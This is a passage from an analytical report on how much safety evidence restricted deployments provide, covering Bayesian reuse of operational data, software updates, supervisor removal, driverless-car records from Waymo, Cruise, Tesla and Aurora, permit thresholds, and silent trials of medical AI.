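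The distance measures how much the mix of conditions has changed, but not how much the change affects risk. If 28% of the driving moved from sunny to cloudy days, the distance would again be 0.28 and the risk might not change at all. If 1% moved into a condition with 100 injuries per million km, the distance would be 0.01, but the average rate would rise by 1. Dividing the driving into many conditions also leaves little evidence about each. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use five factors (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed) with only two levels each, which makes 32 combinations. A million kilometres spread evenly over them leaves about 31,000 km for each, enough to show only that its rate is below 96 injuries per million km.

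### Moving to a new domain

Most small changes don't ruin a system, so discarding all the old evidence after every change would be wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use conservative Bayesian inference as a middle course between discarding the old evidence and relying on it fully. Their method links the old and new domains through one assumption, that the system is no more likely to fail in the new domain than in the old one, and the assessor states how confident they are in it.

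In their example, a car has driven through a city's winter and now faces its summer. They count scenarios, which are short stretches of driving with a beginning and an end. The assessor starts with these beliefs:

- 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000;
- 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

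The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and no winter evidence, the guaranteed confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 earlier winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, so a winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth as much as a summer one.

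Further winter driving adds almost nothing to the evidence about summer, because it bears on summer only through the assumption that links the two seasons. However good the car is in winter, the assessor still allows a 10% chance that it is worse in summer, and only summer driving or better grounds for the assumption can reduce that doubt. The weather figures make 90% confidence in the assumption plausible but don't determine it, since low summer sun might blind a camera that copes with rain.

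Very large amounts of old evidence can even lower the guaranteed confidence. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider a car that moves from one city to another. The assessor is 90% confident that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers in each city, and 95% confident that the second city is no worse than the first. The aim is 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers in the second city, with the human death rate rounded to one per 100 million miles. These are the requirements by their formula:

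| Miles without a death in the first city | Miles without a death needed in the second |
|---|---|
| None | 81 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The last row follows from what the assessor did not specify, even though it looks absurd. After 10 billion clean miles, the best explanation is that the car is almost perfect in the first city. The stated beliefs don't exclude a car that is almost perfect there and bad in the second city, so the worst case gives that possibility more and more weight as clean miles accumulate. An assessor who finds it far-fetched has to explain why and add the reason to the safety case as a separate claim.

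Both examples assume that the new domain is probably no harder than the old one. Moving from winter to summer fits this assumption, but a restricted deployment usually goes from easy conditions to hard ones. An assessor would struggle to justify 90% confidence that a busy junction in November is no harder than a quiet street in June. The 2026 framework is therefore least useful for expansions into harder conditions, which are the ones that matter most.

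One remedy is to make the trial harder than the real service. Salako and colleagues describe a test environment that contains more of the situations known to cause failures. If dark, wet roads made up 40% of the shuttles' trial distance instead of 2%, half a million clean kilometres would lower the upper bound on the winter rate from 90 to 7 per million km. This works only if the dark, wet trips in the trial resemble those in real service, and if the operator has correctly identified the conditions in which the shuttles are likely to fail. A harder trial is also less safe than an easy start, so the operator should do as much of the hard driving as possible in closed streets or with extra staff.

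### Changing the software

A new version of the software also raises the question of whether evidence about the old version supports claims about the new one. Salako and colleagues link the two through "confidence in improvement", the probability that the new version is no worse than the old. They describe several grounds for this confidence, and each is weaker for a retrained neural network than for conventional software.

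When engineers fix a known defect in conventional software, they can often show which parts of the program the repair affects, though repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Retraining a neural network can change its response to every image, including those it used to handle well. If the company has also adopted a better way of building its software, its products should be better on average, but any one of them could still be unusually poor.

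The argument for carrying evidence over is stronger when the only change is the addition of an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only prevent dangerous actions, the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed. This argument doesn't cover a later change to the network behind the monitor. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a change alters the set of failures the monitor has to catch. Suppose the old network made 100 dangerous mistakes over some distance and the monitor caught 99 of them. If the retrained network makes only 50, but they are of a new kind and the monitor catches 45, the car is five times as dangerous because five mistakes go uncaught instead of one.

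After retraining a model, the company needs evidence about the new version. It can replay every recorded near miss to check that old faults haven't returned, and run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one. Where both would have taken the same action, the old outcome is a fair guide to the new, so engineers can concentrate on the cases where they differ. These checks don't cover situations that are missing from the recordings.

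The company can take a starting figure from its own history. If 2 of its last 100 updates made the vehicles worse, it might claim 98% confidence that the next one will not. With an update every week, that still leaves a 65% chance that at least one of the year's 52 updates makes the vehicles worse.

Many companies release an update to a small part of the fleet first and extend it if nothing goes wrong. Koopman's objection in *SCSC Talk* applies to this practice because the new version has not yet been driven any miles, so releasing it repeats the risk of the original launch. His slides for the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), list phased deployment among schemes that "won't work the way you hope they will".

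A short first stage can detect little. Suppose an update raises the shuttles' injury rate to 3.55 per million km, and the operator tries it on two of the twenty shuttles for a week. The two shuttles drive about 1,900 km, and the chance of an injury is 0.7%. Even with a hundred near misses for every injury, there is a 50% chance that the week passes without a near miss, so half of all updates this bad would go on to the rest of the fleet with no injury or near miss recorded.

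An article in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International defends staged releases. It recommends agreeing in advance on thresholds that an update must meet before moving to the next stage, and planning how to restore the earlier software or issue a correction. Only changes that affect safety would go through every stage, while low-risk updates would get a shorter trial. This approach is a sensible way to limit the damage from gross faults, such as a vehicle that won't restart. But somebody has to decide which updates are low-risk, and a small change to a network's training data might have a large effect.

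Staged release can also create a new hazard. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), Bloomfield and colleagues note that several versions may operate at once, and ask for evidence that they interact safely. If the old version waits for other shuttles at a narrow bridge and the new one relies on them to wait, a mixed fleet may jam where a uniform one would not.

Some companies already describe something like Koopman's alternative, in which the safety case justifies each release. Zoox (2026), a robotaxi company, updates its safety case before every safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, and checks that its estimated rate of collisions, injuries and deaths still meets the target. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria, which the company applies to safety-relevant updates, new areas and new vehicles.

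Such a check depends on the quality of the estimate behind it. According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), Zoox had driven three million miles, so its case relies more on analysis than on mileage. Three million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is below one per million miles. That upper limit is about ninety times the human rate, so simulation has to supply the rest of the evidence. Zoox published its framework three weeks after recalling its whole fleet, which illustrates how a problem can reach every vehicle before anyone acts on it.

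No number of past miles can rule out that yesterday's update ruined the software. But if a company changes its software constantly over a billion miles and its mishap rate stays low, that record may be evidence of how well the company makes changes, an idea that comes up in the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*. Such evidence helps with routine updates but gives less support to a new kind of change, such as a different set of sensors. A company in its restricted period also has nothing like a billion miles.

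### Taking the supervisor away

A supervised record reflects the shuttle and its attendant together:

injury rate with an attendant = rate of dangerous failures × chance that the attendant doesn't correct one

A dangerous failure here is one that would injure somebody if nobody stepped in. The attendant is likely to miss a larger share of these failures as the machine improves, because people find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. The figures in this table are invented and assume that each shuttle drives 50,000 km a year.

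| Dangerous failures per million km | How often one attendant's shuttle has one | Chance the attendant misses it | Injuries per million km with the attendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | More than once a day | 0.01% | 1 |
| 500 | Every two weeks | 1% | 5 |
| 10 | Every two years | 20% | 2 |
| 0.05 | Every 400 years | 50% | 0.025 |

Between the first row and the second, the service becomes five times more dangerous even though the machine becomes twenty times better. An operator who relaxes supervision because failures have become rarer does so just when attendants need more help staying alert, such as shorter shifts or a camera that detects when they look away. An attendant's inattention stops mattering much only when the machine is nearly good enough on its own.

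The table also shows that a supervised record is weak evidence about the machine alone. A million kilometres without an injury puts the rate for the machine and attendant together below 3 injuries per million kilometres. If the attendant misses one failure in a hundred, the machine alone could still cause 300 over the same distance. The operator could test the attendant's reliability by staging faults on a closed course, but people pay more attention when they know they are being tested than they do during routine work. Engineers can learn more by replaying each intervention without the attendant and estimating which would have ended in an injury.

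Some hazards appear only after the human attendant is removed. An attendant can drive a stalled shuttle out of a fire engine's way, so few fire engines are blocked during a supervised trial. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, from San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA), has five stages that lead from testing with a safety driver to full driverless service. Permission to advance depends on collisions, disengagements, unplanned stops, obstruction of emergency crews and how often staff have to retrieve a vehicle. The rate of retrievals can hardly be measured while every vehicle carries a driver. The first driverless stage should therefore be small again, however large the supervised fleet has become.

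Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that a description of the operating domain covers where a vehicle runs but not how people run it. Moving supervisors from the vehicle to a control room leaves the streets, hours and weather unchanged, so a safety case tied only to the domain might not account for the change. Exponent recommends a second document describing how trips start, what remote staff do and how the service will grow. A change to that document would prompt a review, as a new street would.

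### How detailed the log has to be

Whether old evidence can be reused also depends on what was recorded at the time. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, published in August 2026, Salako and Muhammad calculate how missing detail affects an assessment, using worked scenarios with invented data.

Their example is a safety monitor that allows a car's planned move or intervenes. It can raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. For each decision, a full log records the software version, the sensor data, the driving conditions, the monitor's choice and the correct choice. Analysts also note whether they observed the correct choice or had to reconstruct it. They then select one software version and one narrow set of conditions, such as a junction with traffic lights on a dry day at 10 to 15 metres per second. A sample log might contain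 50,000 such decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. The coarse version of the same log contains only "four errors".

The imagined assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor errs in at most about one in 9 billion decisions, and needs 95% confidence in a slightly weaker claim. The two logs lead to the same answer until the monitor makes an error, which in this example happens after about 900 billion correct decisions.

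| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed to regain 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| There was one error | About 10 billion |
| The type of error, and that neither type can be vanishingly rare | About 10 trillion |
| The type of error, but not that both types must sometimes occur | No number is enough |

The coarse log makes the monitor look about a thousand times easier to trust again, even though the assessor used the most pessimistic prior each time. To see why in a smaller example, suppose a good monitor raises a false alarm once in 10,000 decisions and misses a hazard once in a billion. A bad monitor raises false alarms at the same rate but misses a hazard once in 1,000 decisions. If the log records an error without specifying its type, that record is 11 times as likely with the bad monitor as with the good one, whereas a recorded missed hazard is a million times as likely.

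If an existing log doesn't separate false alarms from missed hazards, Salako and Muhammad show that assessors should repeat the calculation for every possible split between the two and use the lowest confidence that results, to avoid overstating it. With one error of unknown type, this means assuming whichever type gives the lower confidence.

The usual calculation treats each decision as independent, but good weather lasts for days, and so do the successes that come with it. When Salako and Muhammad allow some doubt about independence, more error-free operation at first raises the guaranteed confidence and then lowers it towards zero, because a very long run without errors starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions. The point at which confidence begins to fall depends on how sure the assessor is of independence, which is another reason to log the conditions along with the outcomes.

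Salako and Muhammad assume that analysts always classify errors correctly, and they don't convert errors by the monitor into injuries on the road.

### What to record during the restricted period

An operator can't recover the conditions of past trips if it didn't record them, so it has to decide what to log before the first trip. It needs to log the distance driven without mishaps as well as the mishaps themselves, because calculating a mishap rate requires both.

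| Record | Later use |
|---|---|
| Distance in each combination of weather, light, road, traffic and speed, including uneventful trips | Reweighting the record for a new season or district |
| Versions of the software, hardware and map on every trip | Separating evidence about the current system from evidence about earlier ones |
| Sensor data around every near miss, and from a random sample of ordinary driving | Replaying the same situations with a retrained model |
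| The type of each error, and how analysts decided on it | Avoiding the false confidence that a bare count of errors gives |
| Who supervised, from where, how many vehicles they watched, and when and why they stepped in | Estimating how the machine would have done alone |
| The expected effect of each change, and the tests that checked it | Finding out how often the company's claims of "no worse" were right |

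There is a precedent for collecting this much data. In a large American trial of connected cars, which Salako and Muhammad cite, researchers recorded vehicle data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts later added the road layout, lighting and weather. Keeping the raw recordings is useful because nobody knows at the start which conditions will affect the network.

The check in the last row of the table takes the least effort and is easy to skip. Before the shuttles run in winter, the operator can use the summer log to predict the number of near misses on wet evenings, and write the prediction down. If it predicts 5 and counts 40, it has learned that its summer evidence doesn't carry over, probably before anyone is hurt. If its predictions hold through several expansions and updates, it has a factual basis for its confidence in the next one.

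## What restricted deployment of driverless vehicles has shown

Since 2020, American companies have tried roughly the same approach with cars and trucks that the town uses with its shuttles. Four of them began under very different limits.

| | First driverless service | First limits | Limits lifted since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Phoenix, 2020 | A suburban area, no freeways | More cities, then freeways |
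| Cruise | San Francisco, 2022 | 30 cars, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., 30 mph, no heavy rain or fog | All hours and the whole city, August 2023 |
| Tesla | Austin, June 2025 | A few cars, invited riders, part of the city, an employee in the passenger seat | A larger area, then some rides with no employee aboard from January 2026 |
| Aurora (trucks) | Dallas to Houston, spring 2025 | One freeway route, by day, in good weather | Night driving, then a route to El Paso |

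Most of the quantitative evidence comes from Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage. The other programmes are useful mainly as examples of incidents and incomplete records.

### How Waymo's evidence grew

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had little driverless experience when it opened its driverless service to the public. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*, a study of crash data from two countries, reports that Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, but only 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020. Even if nobody was injured in those 65,000 miles, the 3/T bound would still allow a rate as high as 46 injury crashes per million miles, about 24 times the rate Waymo now uses for human drivers in Phoenix. The case for starting must have relied on supervised driving, simulation and engineering argument, because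 the driverless record was too short to support it.

Waymo entered San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers. Waymo (2023) announced that it had driven its first million driverless miles by early 2023, with two collisions of the kind that people report to the police. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with any true rate from 0.24 to 7.2 collisions per million miles, a range that easily includes the American average of about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo had therefore moved to a second and much harder city before its driverless record could show whether it crashed less than people do.

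Kusano (2023) compared 7.14 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars drove up to October 2023 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars were in 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That is about 4 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. Chance alone can hardly explain the gap, because the upper end of the 95% interval on 4 crashes is only about 10.

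Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, doubling about every six months after October 2023. With this kind of growth, the confidence horizon stops lengthening.

### The comparison with human drivers in 2026

Waymo reports its results as percentages and as numbers of crashes avoided, and the counts below are calculated from these figures. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, which makes little difference because the benchmark is based on far more crashes.

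| Outcome, over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

The baseline is police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day. It also pools every version of the software, so it measures the programme's overall record more than the current release's performance.

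Across the five areas, human drivers' injury rate ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86. This is some of the best evidence available that a driverless system's safety record can hold up on more dangerous streets. The evidence is weaker for rare harm in new places. Waymo has had no serious-injury crash in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none.

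IIHS did its own count, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers excluded incidents that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own injury figure. But the overall reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, on a small sample, the cars crashed 4% more often than people. The benefit looks smaller when minor crashes are included, though this may be partly because the sensors are so expensive that damage from a light bump can exceed the reporting threshold.

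Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

A rate per mile also doesn't show whether the miles carried passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, and that nearly half its miles now carry no passenger. If exactly half were empty, an 82% reduction per mile would be a 64% reduction per mile with a passenger aboard. This adjustment is fair when comparing Waymo with private cars, which rarely travel empty, but too harsh when comparing it with taxis, which also drive without passengers.

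### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo decides that new software may carry passengers. All of them work at Waymo. The company sets targets before each evaluation and then judges the release against its twelve acceptance criteria. Several concern process, such as whether engineers have finished the hazard analysis and closed known bugs. Others predict behaviour on the road:

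- Collision rates per million miles at each level of severity, compared with an adjusted human benchmark. The prediction combines real collisions with simulations of what near misses could have become.
- Performance in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road.
- Improper stops and strandings, especially near fast roads.
- Compliance with traffic rules.
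- Behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

An expert who owns each method reports on it. A steering committee of senior managers recommends a decision, and a Safety Board takes it.

The Board also decides how to deploy each release. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog from the operating domain, stagger the release across the fleet, set a maximum mileage and divide that mileage among cities. A separate field-safety group monitors the service after the release and can suspend part or all of it.

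This is close to what the theory requires, but it lacks published targets and a single figure for total risk. Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources, so the Board combines the twelve results by judgement. No criterion outranks the others, and failing one seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

None of the four companies seems to have published a calculation of the harm it expected during its restricted period. Favarò and colleagues mention that Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, but that doesn't include an expected number of injuries. The calculation can be simple. Suppose Waymo capped its driving in a new city at 10 million miles, was 90% confident of matching its present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and thought there was a 10% chance of doing twice as badly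 as human drivers, at 7.54. The expected number of injury crashes is 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 75.4, or about 14, against 38 for human drivers. Publishing the calculation would let a regulator challenge inputs such as the 10% and the 7.54, which it can't do while they are private.

### Faults that appeared late

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, after five years of public service on ordinary streets. The next twelve months went badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the earlier events, while Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) cover the later ones.

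| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, Waymo cars drive past closure signs into freeway works in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed its operations. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install new software. |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume. |
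| 11 November | After three cars enter a closed section of Highway 101, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo from the state's freeways. |
| Mid-November | Waymo stops using freeways everywhere in the United States. |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall over closed freeway lanes, with no remedy ready. |

No one was hurt in the freeway events that led to the November recall, but an operator should suspend trips after a near miss such as a car driving at freeway speed among road workers, and Waymo did so twice. Its decisions to restart are harder to defend. The first trips resumed nine days after Waymo began installing the new software. If the problem occurred about once a month, as it did that spring, there would be about a 74% chance of nine days without it even if the software hadn't changed. Waymo presumably also relied on simulation and replayed recordings,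 but the evidence it used, whatever it was, proved wrong within five months.

The events also came in clusters, five on one day and seven on another, so they weren't independent. An operator learns much less about closed lanes from a thousand cars that each pass an open road once than their combined mileage suggests.

The crash comparison could not have given any warning because it covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to make a comparison there. The 271 million miles therefore provide little evidence about safety on freeways.

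American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to, and then set off again while the lights were still flashing. Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and believed that its cars now did better than people at this. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin counted five more incidents that month, after the company said it had made changes to solve the problem. Incidents continued in January, and the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is looking for the cause. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the remedy.

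Passing a stopped school bus almost never injures anyone, so a fleet can do it for years and keep an excellent injury rate. The law against it exists to protect a child who steps out from behind the bus. The school district found from its own records that the remedy was inadequate.

Waymo handled flooding better. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio detected water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo narrowed its operating domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It restricted all 3,791 vehicles while it was still developing the permanent repair, which is the right order once a fault is known.

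Many Waymo cars also halted in traffic at once during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, causing gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*. In January, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and two federal agencies are investigating. One of the November recalls followed a collision and concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of cars affected by the two recalls as 4,488. In late 2026, Waymo was still operating on ordinary streets in 15 cities.

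### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, which General Motors owned, had the most carefully drawn limits of the four. Its first permit to charge passengers, issued in June 2022, allowed only 30 cars, in the quieter parts of San Francisco, late at night and at low speed. In April 2023 Cruise reported that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in similar surroundings. That August, California's utilities commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour across the whole city, despite the fire department's objection that driverless cars kept getting in the way of its crews.

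Within about a week a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV had the company halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night. On the evening of 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The harm caused by the driverless vehicle came largely from a safety measure. It pulled over after the collision, which is a minimum-risk manoeuvre and usually the right response, but the software had misclassified the collision and failed to recognise that someone was underneath. Ordinary driving doesn't test this response, because the vehicle uses it only after a crash. IIHS found 50 crashes of Cruise vehicles between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police, some of them with a safety driver aboard. Even if all 50 had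 ended without a second injury, they would show only that the manoeuvre goes wrong in fewer than about 6% of crashes.

The collision happened at about half past nine, on a busy downtown street. Under the original limits on hours and area, the car would not have been there. The limit on the number of cars was still in force, which made such collisions rarer across the city but no less likely on any one trip.

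The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video in which the car moved off again, which Cruise disputed. A year later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

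Restricted deployment depends on the operator telling the regulator what went wrong. Once officials doubted that Cruise had done so, its earlier mileage was of little help. A company that officials still trusted might have been able to continue after the injury.

### Tesla and Aurora

Tesla's service began in Austin in June 2025. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are Wild* describes the launch as "not without controversy". An employee who could stop the car sat in the passenger seat, so the early safety record reflects how the car and the employee performed together. Tesla reported three crashes for July, its first full month. It withheld the written descriptions of them from the public federal database as confidential business information, so readers could not tell who had hit whom or whether the employee had intervened.

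The number of miles driven matters as much as the crash descriptions. American rules require companies to report crashes but not distance, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage in a form researchers can use. Without a usable figure for Tesla, its critics and supporters have each been free to assume a distance that suits them. Even with a known mileage, three crashes would be poor evidence, because the 95% interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, a 14-fold range.

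*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless vehicles with the mix for human-driven ones. The comparison doesn't need mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. It can show that one type of crash makes up an unusual share of a fleet's crashes, but not how often the fleet crashes, which a council would want to know before letting the service grow.

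Aurora started running driverless trucks on a single freeway route between Dallas and Houston, after several years of hauling freight with drivers aboard. It declared its safety case for the route complete before removing the driver. A few weeks later it put an observer in the driver's seat because the truck manufacturer asked it to, though Aurora maintained that the observer wasn't needed for safety. By October 2025 it reported more than 100,000 driverless miles and no collision that it attributed to its software.

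On a freeway route, past trips resemble future ones more closely than they do for a taxi, because the same trucks pass the same junctions every day. But a crash is likely to be more severe, because a loaded truck at freeway speed carries enormous energy. Driving 100,000 miles without such a collision puts an upper bound of 30 per million miles on the collision rate, about nine times the national crash rate for vehicles of all kinds. Like Waymo in 2020, Aurora was relying almost entirely on what it knew before it removed the human driver.

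### Permits, mileage thresholds and fleet caps

California permits driverless vehicles in stages. A company needs one permit from the DMV to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy its vehicles to the public. The utilities commission issues its own permits for carrying passengers. A company can also be moved back a stage. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the November restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, so the company apparently now needs a person at the wheel on freeways. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

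For years the stages had no fixed mileage requirement. In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring 50,000 miles of testing before a company could move from one stage to the next, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. If a company drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the 3/T bound is 60 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77.

| True injury-crash rate | Chance of 50,000 miles without an injury crash |
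|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 83% |
| Five times as high | 39% |
| Ten times as high | 15% |
| Sixteen times as high | 5% |

So the threshold would stop most cars that are sixteen times as dangerous as human drivers but let through many that are five times as dangerous. For serious injuries, where the human rate is 0.21, the bound is nearly 300 times the baseline, too high to rule out any rate of interest. Having a safety driver in the car weakens the evidence further.

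The threshold is better at revealing frequent faults. A fault that occurs more often than about once in 17,000 miles will probably appear at least once. A car that needs rescuing every thousand miles would need it about fifty times before reaching the threshold, enough to measure the rate to within 30% or so and to study each case. A threshold of this size is a reasonable way to keep out a developer whose cars don't yet work, but a regulator would be mistaken to treat meeting it as evidence that the cars are safe.

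Other rules limit the number of vehicles. An American manufacturer that wants to sell cars without a steering wheel or other required equipment can ask for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The cap doesn't apply to Waymo's converted passenger cars, which keep their controls. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles limited type approval to small series of 1,500 cars of each type per year. These caps still allow a lot of driving. If 2,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles, and human drivers would have about 470 injury crashes over that distance. A fixed cap also doesn't adjust to evidence from the fleet, so it restricts a car that has been proven safe as much as one whose safety is in doubt.

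Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes nearer to restricted deployment as the safety-case templates describe it. Its standard is a careful and competent human driver, which is stricter than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in 2027 but to allow pilots of passenger services from spring 2026. A permit for such a service specifies the area, the vehicles and the period, and can carry other conditions. Officials can ask for evidence when the permit ends, but the Act does not specify how much they should require. They will have to decide soon, because Waymo has chosen London and Munich for its first deployments in Europe.

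### Small harm, late surprises

Measurable harm stayed small. Over their first 7 million driverless miles, Waymo's vehicles had about 16 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, so the totals show no temporary rise in risk to justify. This was lucky in the sense that nobody outside the company could have known in 2020 that it would happen, and the next developer's early miles may not be as safe. Cruise had also reported fewer collisions than human drivers, months before one of its vehicles injured a pedestrian in October 2023.

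It is harder to tell whether evidence or commercial pressure moved the limits, because the companies don't publish their reasoning for each step. The timing suggests that both played a part. Waymo left freeways until last, after city streets, and it cut its domain within hours of the flood. But it entered San Francisco before its driverless record could show much, and it twice returned to freeways with repairs that didn't hold. Cruise expanded from 30 cars at night to the whole city at all hours in fourteen months. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, expects more such trouble for as long as business pressure keeps the fleets growing.

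His reason is that rare situations missing from the training data add up, as in the example he gave with Wagner, and a small fleet won't encounter most of them. If a situation comes up once in 5 million miles on average, Waymo had about a 1% chance of encountering it in its 65,000 early driverless miles and an 18% chance in its first million. At 4 million miles a week, it comes up about every nine days. To the company, this looks like a run of new problems after years of good performance, although the cars may have had the same weakness from the start.

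Companies handle unfamiliar situations by having the car request help from a person in a control room. Koopman thinks current robotaxis could not run in general service without this. For it to work, he says, the car must detect that it can't handle the situation, and the assistant must understand the situation, have the time and controls to resolve it, and avoid mistakes. Waymo describes the assistants as giving the car extra information, and points to an outside audit of its programme. A small deployment doesn't test how well control-room staff cope when many cars stop at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut.

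Regulators could ask for some of this knowledge in advance, at no risk to anyone. An operator can switch off the traffic lights on a closed course, set out cones in odd patterns, put a dummy under a stationary car, and have every vehicle call the control room at once. These tests would provide the same knowledge faster than another million miles of driving on quiet streets.

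## Restricted deployment in medicine and general-purpose AI

A hospital can learn a good deal about a model before it affects anyone's care. In a silent trial, the model runs on data from current patients, but the staff who treat them don't see its output. Researchers later compare that output with what the doctors found. Cases accumulate quickly, and because the model's mistakes don't reach patients, they add nothing to the expected-harm sum.

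Silent trials are medicine's version of shadow mode, with the advantage that an X-ray stays the same whatever a program makes of it.

### What silent trials reveal and miss

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney has a blockage. In development it scored 0.90, meaning that, given one infant with a blockage and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the infant with the blockage 90% of the time. The team then ran it silently on new patients, without letting its predictions affect their treatment, and the score fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The new infants differed in age and in which kidney had the blockage, and the image format had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

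Testing a model on rare diseases still takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of cases of a particular cancer, the model would have to catch 300 out of 300. If 1 scan in 1,000 shows that cancer, the hospital needs about 300,000 scans to find that many cases. But collecting the scans puts nobody at risk, so the hospital doesn't have to accept a risk of harm to get evidence, as the shuttle operator does.

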